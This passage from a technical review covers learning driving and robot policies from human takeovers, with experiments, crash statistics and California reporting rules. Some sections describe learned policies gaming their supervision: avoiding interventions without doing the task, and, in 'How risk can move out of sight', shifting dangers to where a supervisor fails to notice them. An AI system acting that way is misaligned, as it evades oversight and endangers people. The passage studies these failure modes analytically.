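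Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT with a prior that should have been useless, a policy trained from scratch on the takeover signal alone. This policy landed successfully nearly half the time, but its probabilities contained nothing that the takeovers hadn't already provided, and further training with RIFT made no meaningful difference. RIFT needs a prior that contains information about the task, which a moderate success rate doesn't guarantee.

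The experiments also simplified the prior, because using its actual log-probabilities sometimes made training unstable. The researchers replaced them with a bell curve of fixed width around the prior's most likely action, so the reward became a penalty on the squared distance from that action. This penalty doesn't depend on how confident the prior was. At a junction, it would pull the car toward waiting just as strongly whether the prior gave waiting a slightly higher probability than the alternatives or a probability of one.

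### The same failure with human timing

A separate group seems to have run into the same problem while preparing a comparison for *GAINS*, described earlier. In the cabinet-opening task, human operators decided when to take over from the robot arm, and a trained program then supplied the correction. RLIF without a task reward got worse after about 3,000 steps, which *GAINS* attributes to the robot mainly learning to avoid interventions.

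This was one comparison on one task, and the researchers didn't test their explanation separately. But people chose when to intervene, unlike in the lander experiments. The result also suggests that an early improvement can be misleading. At first, avoiding takeovers and doing the task may require much the same changes, such as not knocking into things, and they may start to require different ones only after the obvious errors are gone.

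The remedy was to add a reward of 10 for success to the usual −1 for a takeover and −1 for a safety violation. Success then scores higher than doing nothing, but how much higher depends on the discount factor, which was 0.97. A success 50 steps away, the length of a cabinet episode, is worth about 2.2 at the start, more than the combined penalty for two immediate takeovers. In a task with 200-step episodes, a success at the very end is worth only 0.02 at the start, far less than the penalty for a single takeover.

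A large success reward can also outweigh the penalties for takeovers and unsafe behaviour. *GAINS* estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action and normally chooses actions by the worse part of that range. When the researchers included nearly the whole range, training became less efficient. They suggest that the high rewards for success had outweighed the penalties. In another test, a change that slowed learning from successes cut the success rate by 30.7%. The resulting policy caused fewer safety violations but, like the hovering lander to a lesser degree, often failed to make enough progress.

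### Would a stricter driver be enough?

Takeovers can be a sufficient reward signal if the driver reacts to every lapse in quality. Luo and colleagues' theory for RLIF supports this. They prove that any policy that is optimal under a strict supervisor remains optimal under a more lenient one, so leniency can only add to the policies that maximize the takeover reward. As the supervisor's tolerance approaches zero, so does the loss it allows. Their robot arm learned to insert a peg and unfold a cloth without a task reward, which shows that human supervision can be informative enough for short tasks.

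People may not supervise in this way. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Just before an intervention, the robot's individual actions looked hardly worse than at other times, but its progress had stalled over the preceding steps.

A safety driver who behaved the same way would eventually take over from a car that kept waiting at a clear junction, so waiting forever would no longer score as well as turning. If the driver took over after ten seconds, turning at once and turning after nine seconds would still score the same, but the car could wait needlessly for much less time without losing reward. The policy would also need to know how long it had been waiting to tell an acceptable wait from one that was about to cause a takeover.

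However, these participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. A safety driver who watches only for danger may let the car wait. The rule Luo and colleagues assume also poorly predicted when these participants would intervene. It identified 45% of their interventions, and only 11% of the moments it picked out were interventions.

In another test with four people and two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. A method with a task reward also failed, so both may have needed more training, and the result isn't clear evidence of the tie problem.

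### Adding a goal

A reward for progress would also break the tie at the junction, and Pronovost and colleagues point out that designers can add such terms to their objective. But as with the distance reward, a car rewarded for progress may accept a high risk of a takeover to avoid a delay. A route command is less likely to encourage risk. It rules out circling the block or taking the wrong exit, but the car can still wait.

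A good prior has an advantage over a progress reward because it favours different actions in different situations. A progress reward favours moving at a red light as much as at a green one, so it needs a penalty to hold the car back. A policy cloned from competent drivers should favour waiting at the red light and moving at the green one. But it may also have copied the drivers' bad habits. If they rolled through stop signs and the safety driver doesn't intervene when the car does the same, RIFT gives the policy no incentive to change.

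None of this evidence comes from cars. The supervisors in the RIFT experiments were programs, and Pronovost and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The amount of training would also be a practical obstacle, since a person would have to watch for almost 70 hours to supervise their 2.5 million steps at ten steps per second.

The priors were also unusually well matched to the supervisors because both came from the same expert, or from rules based on its behaviour. In most tests, they therefore reflected the same goal. A car company would probably clone its prior from ordinary drivers and collect takeovers from safety drivers, who may have different standards. A cloned policy is also least reliable in situations caused by its own mistakes. Safety drivers are most likely to take over in those situations, and RIFT would then have to rely on probabilities learned from very few examples.

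## What a takeover does and does not measure

A reward based on takeovers relies on the safety driver, who can respond late, react to something that isn't a fault, or miss a danger. Training can average out some of these errors, but the policy may learn to exploit others.

### Late and inconsistent timing

For *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at handling tasks. Each operator watched every video five times, each time marking when they would have stepped in. More than half of these moments shifted by over 10 frames between viewings, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the less consistent operator, 13% shifted by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

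A car at 50 km/h covers about 5 metres in a third of a second and 46 metres in 3.3 seconds. If safety drivers were as inconsistent as this operator, a driver might react to the same mistake before a junction on one drive and after it on another.

It is hard to tell whether they are. The operators had nothing at stake, so they may have paid less attention than someone in a moving car. But after the first viewing they knew how each video would end, which a safety driver never does. The test also measured only how much their timing varied, not how long after the robot's mistake they reacted.

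As with RLIF, a late takeover can lead the algorithm to penalize a sensible attempt to recover. If a car enters a bend too fast and the driver takes over just as it brakes, an algorithm trained on only a handful of drives may learn not to brake in bends.

Inconsistent timing adds noise, because the same command gets a penalty on one drive and none on the next. Moving every correction earlier by a fixed amount would compensate for the typical delay but not for the variation.

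### Learning a range of outcomes

An ordinary critic estimates only the average total reward that will follow an action. The method in *GAINS* estimates the whole range of possible totals. Suppose a robot can push a box hard or gently. The hard push earns 9 points half of the time and −1 the other half, when the supervisor steps in. The gentle push always earns 3.5. An ordinary critic rates the hard push at 4 and ranks it above the gentle one.

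GAINS trains several critics that each estimate a series of quantiles, such as the total reward that an action will fall below 10% of the time. The robot samples several actions from its policy, averages the lower part of each action's range, and carries out the action with the highest average. With the cut-off at 70%, as in one of the published examples, the hard push scores only about 1.9, so the robot pushes gently. This caution affects which actions the robot tries during training, but the policy still learns from averages over the whole range.

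The researchers also discard the critics' highest estimates when they calculate training targets. They had noticed that robots kept returning to bad situations even after repeated corrections, and they attributed this to critics overrating those situations.

In simulation, GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials on a box-arranging task, well ahead of RLIF. Without the cautious choice of actions, its success rate fell by 13.4% and the robot committed 28 more safety violations during training. On two easier tasks, a method that relied more on copying corrections did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other comparison methods, probably because a trained program supplied reliable corrections.

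GAINS exceeded 90% success within an hour on two real robot arms, one picking up a spoon and the other plugging in a USB connector. RLIF did poorly with the connector, and the researchers suspect that people intervened late or inaccurately because they couldn't see the socket clearly.

These results support learning a range of outcomes, but they don't show that better handling of human timing caused the improvement. Outcomes also vary because some attempts succeed and others fail, and the published comparisons don't vary the supervisor's consistency separately. The method would also do little to correct for a constant delay. If a driver always reacted two seconds late, the method would attribute the takeover to the same wrong command in every drive, and its estimates would have no spread to reveal the error.

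### Takeovers without a fault

Some takeovers have nothing to do with the car's driving. Wayve's researchers could discard these by hand with their "undo" command, but Zhou and colleagues had 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests to sort. Their method, DRARL, searches each recording for a reason for the takeover and sets the takeover aside if it finds none.

Zhou and colleagues assume that a learned policy usually fails when another road user behaves in a way that was rare in the policy's past experience. They therefore trained a prediction model on that experience. For each nearby road user, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. DRARL classes the behaviour as unfamiliar if the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions. It works back from the takeover to find when each road user first behaved in an unfamiliar way. In one example, the model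 predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up.

DRARL then recreates the scene in a simulator and retrains the policy there. In some episodes the pedestrian speeds up exactly as in the recording, so the policy can learn to handle it. In others, a behaviour model with some randomness controls the pedestrian from that moment on, which makes the training more varied.

The researchers rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cut in sharply. They retrained the policy on no more than 5% of each type and tested it on all the cases. The table compares DRARL with training on a plain replay of the recordings and with a version that picked the start of the problem at random.

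| Training method | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random start | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the remaining cases the car got stuck. This happened in 39% of the crossing cases with a random start, so a policy that learns from the wrong moment may become too hesitant. With DRARL, the car still got stuck in 18% of those cases.

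This experiment is also evidence from driving that the moment of takeover is a poor guide to when the mistake began. When Zhou and colleagues treated the takeover as the start of the problem, retraining hardly improved the policy. Treating the earliest possible moment as the start wasn't best either.

There is less evidence that DRARL can recognise a harmless takeover. The researchers tested this on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each as a casual takeover. DRARL correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of the frames, and in 99.7% when it ignored road users more than 20 metres away. But a recording contains many frames, and if DRARL judged them one at a time in this test and its errors were independent, checking ten frames per recording would produce a false reason in about 54% of harmless recordings, or 3% with the 20-metre limit.

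Another test covered takeovers caused by faulty perception rather than a faulty policy. The researchers put rubbish in the car's path that its perception system missed, and a program that could detect it stood in for the driver. DRARL correctly found no fault in the policy in 94.7% of 600 frames.

DRARL may also discard takeovers that reveal a fault. If a car drifts toward the kerb on an empty street, no other road user has done anything unusual, so DRARL would classify the takeover as casual. Zhou and colleagues limit their method to problems that begin with abnormal behaviour by other road users. A company that used it would need another way to check the takeovers it classified as casual before discarding them.

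### The takeover that never came in Tempe

A needless takeover leaves a record that someone can review, but when a driver misses a danger, the log may look like that of an ordinary drive.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

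Just Auto reported that the car's sensors first registered Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. At that speed, it was roughly 115 metres from her. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to reduce erratic behaviour. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber relied on the driver to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert the driver.

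The driver had been watching a television show on her phone, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If Herzberg had cleared the lane just in time, there might have been no takeover and no collision. A reward based on takeovers would then have scored the car's failure to brake as good driving.

Investigators and critics have disagreed about why the driver wasn't watching. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, points out that the car had completed the test route 72 times and argues that such routine inevitably erodes vigilance. Green therefore objects to the NTSB naming the driver as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributing factor. But METRO Magazine quotes the NTSB's finding that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber contributed to the crash.

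The disagreement matters for training as well as for blame. If the driver's conduct was the main problem, a company could get better takeover data by choosing and supervising its drivers more carefully. If the routine was the problem, any driver's data would get worse on a familiar route with a car that rarely fails. One crash can't settle this, or show how quickly drivers stop paying attention as they come to trust a car.

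Even a modest loss of attention would distort the results, though. The number of takeovers per kilometre depends on how often the car makes a mistake and how many mistakes the driver catches. Suppose an update halves the number of mistakes, but the driver pays less attention because the car drives better, and catches 60% of them instead of 90%. Takeovers fall by two-thirds, so the car appears to have improved more than it has. Uncaught mistakes double, from 10% of the old total to 20%.

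### How risk can move out of sight

Missed dangers distort the reward most when the driver consistently misses the same kind. A policy can then reduce takeovers by moving dangers to where the driver doesn't notice them, as well as by removing them. Suppose a driver takes over whenever they notice a close pass, but notices 90% of those on the near side of the car and only 10% of those on the far side. A policy that makes one close pass per 100 km, always on the near side, averages 0.9 takeovers over that distance. A policy that makes five, always on the far side, averages 0.5. The second policy scores higher under a reward that counts only takeovers, although it makes five times as many close passes.

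Experiments support parts of this argument. The Road Runner agent trained by Saunders and colleagues exploited a consistent blind spot, but its supervisor was a program and the game gave the agent extra points for dying there. In the lander experiments by Pronovost and colleagues, random misses did little harm to RIFT, so the pattern of misses may matter more than their number.

The Tempe crash shows that a safety driver can miss a fatal danger, but not that training made the car more likely to create one. The claim that a real car would learn to shift risk to where its driver doesn't look is an inference from these separate pieces of evidence. How fast this could happen is also uncertain. The Atari agent needed millions of frames, and a car with few takeovers might learn too slowly to discover what its driver overlooks.

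A company could look for signs that drivers are noticing less by comparing takeovers with near misses in the car's sensor records. A possible sign is an update that reduces takeovers but not near misses.

### How much driving it takes to measure a rare event

As a car improves, takeovers also become too rare to measure quickly. Suppose they occur independently at an average rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

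e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that a car needs fewer than one takeover per 10,000 km, a company has to drive it 30,000 km without any. The requirement rises to about 47,000 km if one takeover occurs and about 63,000 km if two occur.

Comparing two versions of the software takes much more driving. Suppose an update cuts the true takeover rate from one per 10,000 km to one per 20,000 km. The company would have to drive each version roughly 460,000 km to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. By then it would probably have released several more updates.

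These calculations assume that the rate stays constant and that the test roads are typical of where the car will drive. They also bound the rate of takeovers, not mistakes. If the driver catches only half of the mistakes, the upper bound on the mistake rate after a run with no takeovers is 6/n instead of 3/n.

The scarcity of takeovers also limits training. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 km per takeover for automated cars in the United States. At 30 km/h and ten steps per second, a reward of −1 at each takeover and 0 otherwise would be nonzero about once every 56 million steps, so a fleet could drive for weeks without learning anything new from it.

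Even a whole state's test cars would produce few examples of takeovers. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 4.192 million of the more than 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year were driverless. At one takeover per 47,000 km, the remaining 4.8 million miles would yield only about 165, split between all the companies. Saunders and colleagues needed 120 examples to teach their supervisor program a single type of catastrophe in Pong. DRARL addresses this scarcity by turning each takeover into many simulated practice scenes.

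### California's takeover reports

For years, California's annual disengagement reports were a prominent public source of takeover figures. Companies had to report a takeover if the technology failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. Someone therefore had to judge whether a takeover had been necessary for safety, and a company that interpreted this requirement more narrowly could report fewer takeovers.

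A change in the reporting rules could also alter the figures without any change in the driving. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed counting nearly all takeovers, including those that a company judged unnecessary after running a simulation. It would have exempted only planned tests and arrivals at the edge of the car's permitted area. A company that had been leaving out takeovers it judged unnecessary would have appeared to get worse when the rule took effect.

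The choice of roads can matter even more. In this invented example, Company B's cars need half as many takeovers as Company A's on each type of road, but B does most of its testing in the city.

| Company | City driving | Motorway driving | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 km, 100 takeovers | 900,000 km, 90 takeovers | one per 5,300 km |
| B | 900,000 km, 450 takeovers | 100,000 km, 5 takeovers | one per 2,200 km |

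Company A looks more than twice as good overall, although its cars are worse on both types of road. This is one reason Knox and colleagues objected to miles per takeover as a measure.

The reports also excluded driving on private roads, testing in other states, simulation and services with a deployment permit, as the California DMV noted when it released the latest figures in February 2026. The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

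Companies told the California DMV that takeovers were no longer a meaningful measure of safety and that they relied on more direct indicators, such as collision rates compared with those of human drivers. The companies had an interest in reporting less, but that doesn't make them wrong. The department accepted their recommendation to drop the reporting requirement.

California adopted the replacement rules on 28 April 2026. Starting 120 days after the rules take effect, companies must send the California DMV monthly reports of each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, including the cause and location. They can't leave out a failure just because a simulation suggests it would have been harmless. They must also report miles driven, crashes and hard braking on faster roads. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at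 more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second.

A system failure here means a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. Depending on how the company interprets "malfunction", a takeover may not count if the system is working normally but pulls into a gap that is too small. That may suit a regulator who wants fewer routine takeovers in the figures. But the most useful takeovers for training a policy are those prompted by a working system's bad decisions, so companies still need their own logs.

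The braking reports don't depend on whether a driver was paying attention, but they would make a poor reward by themselves, because a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child has done the right thing.

### Crash rates without a safety driver

Once a company removes its safety drivers, it can no longer count their takeovers, but it can still count crashes. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives Waymo's own comparison of their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, in crashes per million miles.

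| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require. It also adjusted the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

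Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin their rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study counted a different type of crash and covered an earlier period, so its percentage isn't directly comparable with Waymo's. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

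A low rate of injury crashes is much better evidence of safety than a low takeover rate, because it measures actual harm rather than drivers' predictions of harm. But crashes are even rarer than takeovers. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without such a crash lowers the upper bound to 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

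Crashes are also too rare to replace takeovers as a training signal. At Waymo's rate, a car would drive about 1.5 million miles between injury crashes, and a safety driver is supposed to prevent those crashes.

Crash rates, like takeovers in the penalty reward, are also a poor measure of whether a car stops and stays put. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved. California's new rules require companies that test without a driver to report when a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. The California DMV had proposed such reports in April 2025, after learning of stopped driverless cars in 2021 and 2022.

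## Imitating the driver's corrections

After taking over, a safety driver usually does what the car should have done. Interactive imitation learning trains the policy to copy the driver's actions, so it needs no reward. A correction can also show the policy what to do instead, while a penalty only discourages what it did. For example, if the car is waiting at a clear junction and the driver takes over and drives off, the policy gets an example of driving off.

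### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in a paper that also showed how a cloned policy's errors can compound. The expert drives first, and a policy learns to copy the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the command they would have given. A new policy trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

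The policy therefore learns from situations that its own mistakes produced. Let ε now be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's command in situations the policy itself reaches. Over a drive of T steps,

policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert does all the driving afterwards. Suppose the policy errs once in 10,000 steps and the expert can put any mistake right at a cost of 3. A drive of 100 steps then has an expected extra cost of at most 0.03, and doubling the length of the drive only doubles it. For a cloned policy, the worst case quadruples.

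The bound depends on whether the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. A driver can easily correct a small drift toward the kerb, so u is small. But if the car enters a bend too fast for anyone to keep it on the road, one wrong command can spoil the rest of the drive. In that case u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning. The policy must also be able to copy the expert well in every situation it gets into, which is harder than copying an expert who avoids difficult situations.

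Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert supplying the steering labels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off, and the game then puts it back. A policy cloned from the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were much alike and seldom showed how to recover. With about 1,000 new labels per round, DAgger's policy almost stopped falling after five rounds and never fell after 15.

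Cloning failed differently in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger supplied such examples once the learner got stuck.

### Steering a car that doesn't respond

Labelling is harder for a person than for a planning program. In the simplest form of DAgger, the policy controls the car while the human provides labels by turning a steering wheel that has no effect. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, feels the car respond and adjusts. Without that response, it is hard to tell how much steering is enough.

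People can also label the recording afterwards, but this takes a lot of work. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, by Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues, points out that a 30-second task at 20 commands per second needs 600 labels, each a guess at the right movement.

DAgger can share control by tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the car obeys the human or the policy. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this works poorly when the expert is human. The car obeys some of the driver's commands and ignores others, which feels like a delay in the steering, and people respond to delay by overcorrecting. Pilots can set an aircraft oscillating in much the same way. The coin toss also leaves a half-trained policy in control at moments when the human would rather drive.

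### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues' human-gated (HG) method lets the human decide when to switch control, much as a safety driver does in ordinary work. A policy cloned from ordinary driving controls the car while the human watches. When the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take over, drive until it is safe again and hand control back. The computer adds only the stretches under human control to the training data. After several drives, it trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, including the original demonstrations.

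Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. All three methods began with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert commands and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human's commands took effect less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay made the labels worse.

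They also trained and tested policies on a real car, an MG GS, using five arrangements of obstacles. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and stayed on the road.

The car was real but the obstacles were simulated. The person making the corrections could see the obstacles and used an extra steering wheel and pedals, while a separate safety driver watched over the car. The policy received exact distances to the lane edges and obstacles, so it didn't have to find them in a camera image.

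Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance of their result, and they treat it as a reason for further tests. The published rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove as far with no collisions, its true rate could still, by the 3/n rule, be as high as three per kilometre, which is three times the rate observed for the other two. The six departures are stronger evidence against cloning. If the cloned and HG-DAgger policies were equally good and departures were independent, the chance that all six would occur under the cloned policy would be less than 2%. But several of the departures may have had the same cause.

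The takeovers also helped show where the policy was unreliable. Kelly and colleagues built the policy from several neural networks and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty during the most recent quarter of the takeovers and treated situations above it as risky. In simulation, the policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. They suggest that a car could use such a threshold to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

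### Learning to recover but not to stay out of trouble

HG-DAgger's main weakness is that it learns only from what happens after the takeover. Suppose a car tends to drift toward the kerb, and the driver takes over each time and steers back. The new data cover the return from the kerb but not the middle of the lane, where the drift began. A policy could copy every correction perfectly and still keep drifting and recovering. Spencer and colleagues show that a policy trained this way can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.

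The policy also copies the driver's weaknesses, which helps explain why HG-DAgger did much worse than RLIF in Luo and colleagues' simulations when the supervisors were poor.

Spencer and colleagues' answer is Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also uses the driving that the human left alone. EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for giving command a in situation s, and the car chooses the command with the lowest cost. The method counts most of the driving before a takeover as good enough and the last few steps as bad. Training then adds up three kinds of penalty:

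- for a good-enough step, max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- for a bad step, max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- for a step of the driver's correction, the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over every other command a′

B is the cost that separates good enough commands from bad ones, and the researchers set it to zero. Suppose the car is heading for the kerb just before a takeover and the command to go straight has a cost of −1. The penalty is 1, and training raises the cost until it reaches zero. In the middle of the lane, a command with a cost of −2 is already good enough, so it incurs no penalty, even if another command would be slightly better. If the driver takes over and steers left when steering left has a cost of 0.5 and going straight has a cost of 0.2, the penalty is 0.3, and training lowers the cost of steering left relative to going straight.

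The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn indoors. A person supervised the car and tried to intervene as consistently as possible. EIL counted the last 15 steps before a takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad.

| Driver or method | Human-controlled steps before collisions stopped | All steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness | Average distance to obstacles |
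|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | never stopped within 1,680 | never stopped within 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner than EIL and kept slightly further from obstacles. But its policy weaved from side to side, as one would expect from data that was mostly sharp corrections. EIL's policy steered much more smoothly but required twice as much driving. The experiment covered one corner and one supervisor, so the exact differences may not mean much.

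In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the supervisor intervened. A very strict supervisor slowed learning because the car seldom got far enough into trouble to learn from it, and a very lenient one gave hardly any corrections. Inconsistent supervision also limited learning. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) added a racing game in which the supervising program often scored similar-looking situations very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

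Missed dangers do more harm in EIL than in HG-DAgger because EIL also learns from uninterrupted driving. If a car passes too close to a cyclist while the driver is looking elsewhere, HG-DAgger ignores those steps, but EIL counts them as good enough. EIL also counts needless waiting as good enough if the driver tolerates it.

### Giving corrections more weight

Mandlekar and colleagues also keep the robot's own actions in the training data, but for a different reason. A policy retrained only on corrections may change so much that it makes new mistakes, for which there are no corrections yet. Including the robot's earlier actions keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it tends to reach situations where a human has already shown what to do.

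Simply pooling the data would give the corrections too little weight, since the robot is usually in control for longer. Intervention Weighted Regression therefore draws half of every training batch from the corrections and half from the robot's own actions. With 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human ones, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with people supervising remotely by smartphone. The figures are success rates after three rounds of corrections. "Full demonstrations" means the humans spent the same effort performing the whole task themselves.

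| Method | Threading a rod through a ring | Loading a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Pooled data without weighting | 74.7% | – |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Keeping the robot's actions made no difference to the final result on the threading task until the researchers added the weighting. Their method still reached 87.3% and 85.6% on the two tasks when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, so most of the gain came from how it used the corrections rather than from better corrections.

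The benefit could be smaller for a car. Mandlekar and colleagues note that driving usually tolerates small errors, since many slightly different commands will keep a car on the road, whereas inserting a coffee pod requires a precise sequence of movements. Their method also copies the robot's actions just before a takeover, which EIL would label as bad. On a motorway, copying them might be harmless, but if the robot's usual mistake is to brake late, half of every batch may contain examples of it.

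### Modelling why people step in

EIL has to assume that a human intervenes as soon as the car's driving stops being good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace this rule with a model of the decision. A person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if the difference seems worth the effort. The probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = Σ π(a) × Φ(log π(a) − E[log π(a′)] − c)

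The sum runs over the commands a that the person might give, and π(a) is the probability of each. E[log π(a′)] is the average of log π(a′) over the commands a′ that the person expects from the robot. c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a driver would steer left with probability 0.9 and go straight with probability 0.1, and expects the car to go straight. With c = 1, the model gives a takeover probability of about 81%. If the driver would choose each command half the time, the probability falls to 16%. So when the driver doesn't take over, going straight was probably nearly as good as steering left.

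The driver's policy is unknown, so MILE uses the policy being trained instead. It adjusts this policy, along with a second network that models what the driver expects the car to do, until the predicted takeovers match the recorded ones. At the same time, it trains the policy to copy the driver's corrections. If the driver lets the car go straight, training can reduce the mismatch by making the policy more likely to go straight.

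After four rounds of three recordings each, a real robot arm trained with MILE put a block through a closely fitting hole in 80% of trials, while HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression improved little. MILE also did well in simulation, and on two tasks it eventually outperformed the expert that supplied the corrections. But the simulated humans in these simulations decided when to step in according to MILE's own model, which gave MILE an advantage.

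A study with ten people provides better evidence for the model, which predicted their interventions more accurately than either a standard neural network or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. However, the model's predictions use only the current situation, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while.

In principle, MILE could handle a driver who trusts the car too much, because it models the driver's expectations separately from their approval. Such a driver may fail to take over because they expect the car to brake. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations are accurate and leave mistaken ones to future work.

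### Letting the robot ask

All these methods need a human who watches constantly. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests a takeover instead. It does so when several copies of its policy disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The user sets how often the robot may ask, and the method chooses its thresholds to match.

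In a simulated test, ten people each supervised three robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58%.

Requesting a takeover is more useful for a fleet of warehouse robots than for a car at speed, which may have only a second or two to make the request. The car must also detect in time that something is wrong, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe. Requested takeovers are unsuitable as a penalty because they reflect the robot's uncertainty, not a human's judgement that it was driving badly, but the corrections that follow are as useful as any others.

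### TakeAD: preferring the expert's command

A correction can also be treated as a comparison in which the driver's command is better than the car's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions researchers who proposed this in 2020 but did not test it. Liu and colleagues use such comparisons in TakeAD to refine a driving model that had already learned by imitation.

The expert in TakeAD is a program, PDM-Lite, which reads the exact positions of other vehicles and the state of every traffic sign directly from the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite runs alongside the model and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if the model's steering differs too much from its own. Liu and colleagues discard recordings in which the expert itself crashed, got stuck or left the route.

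Each round of training has two stages. In the DAgger stage, the model learns to imitate the expert on both the takeover data and the original demonstrations. Since the expert takes control and the takeover data cover only those two seconds, this stage is closer to HG-DAgger than to the original DAgger.

The other stage uses a form of direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward. For each recorded situation, let y⁺ be the expert's action and y⁻ the action that the model currently considers most likely. The loss is

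L = −log σ(β log π(y⁺) − β log π(y⁻) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

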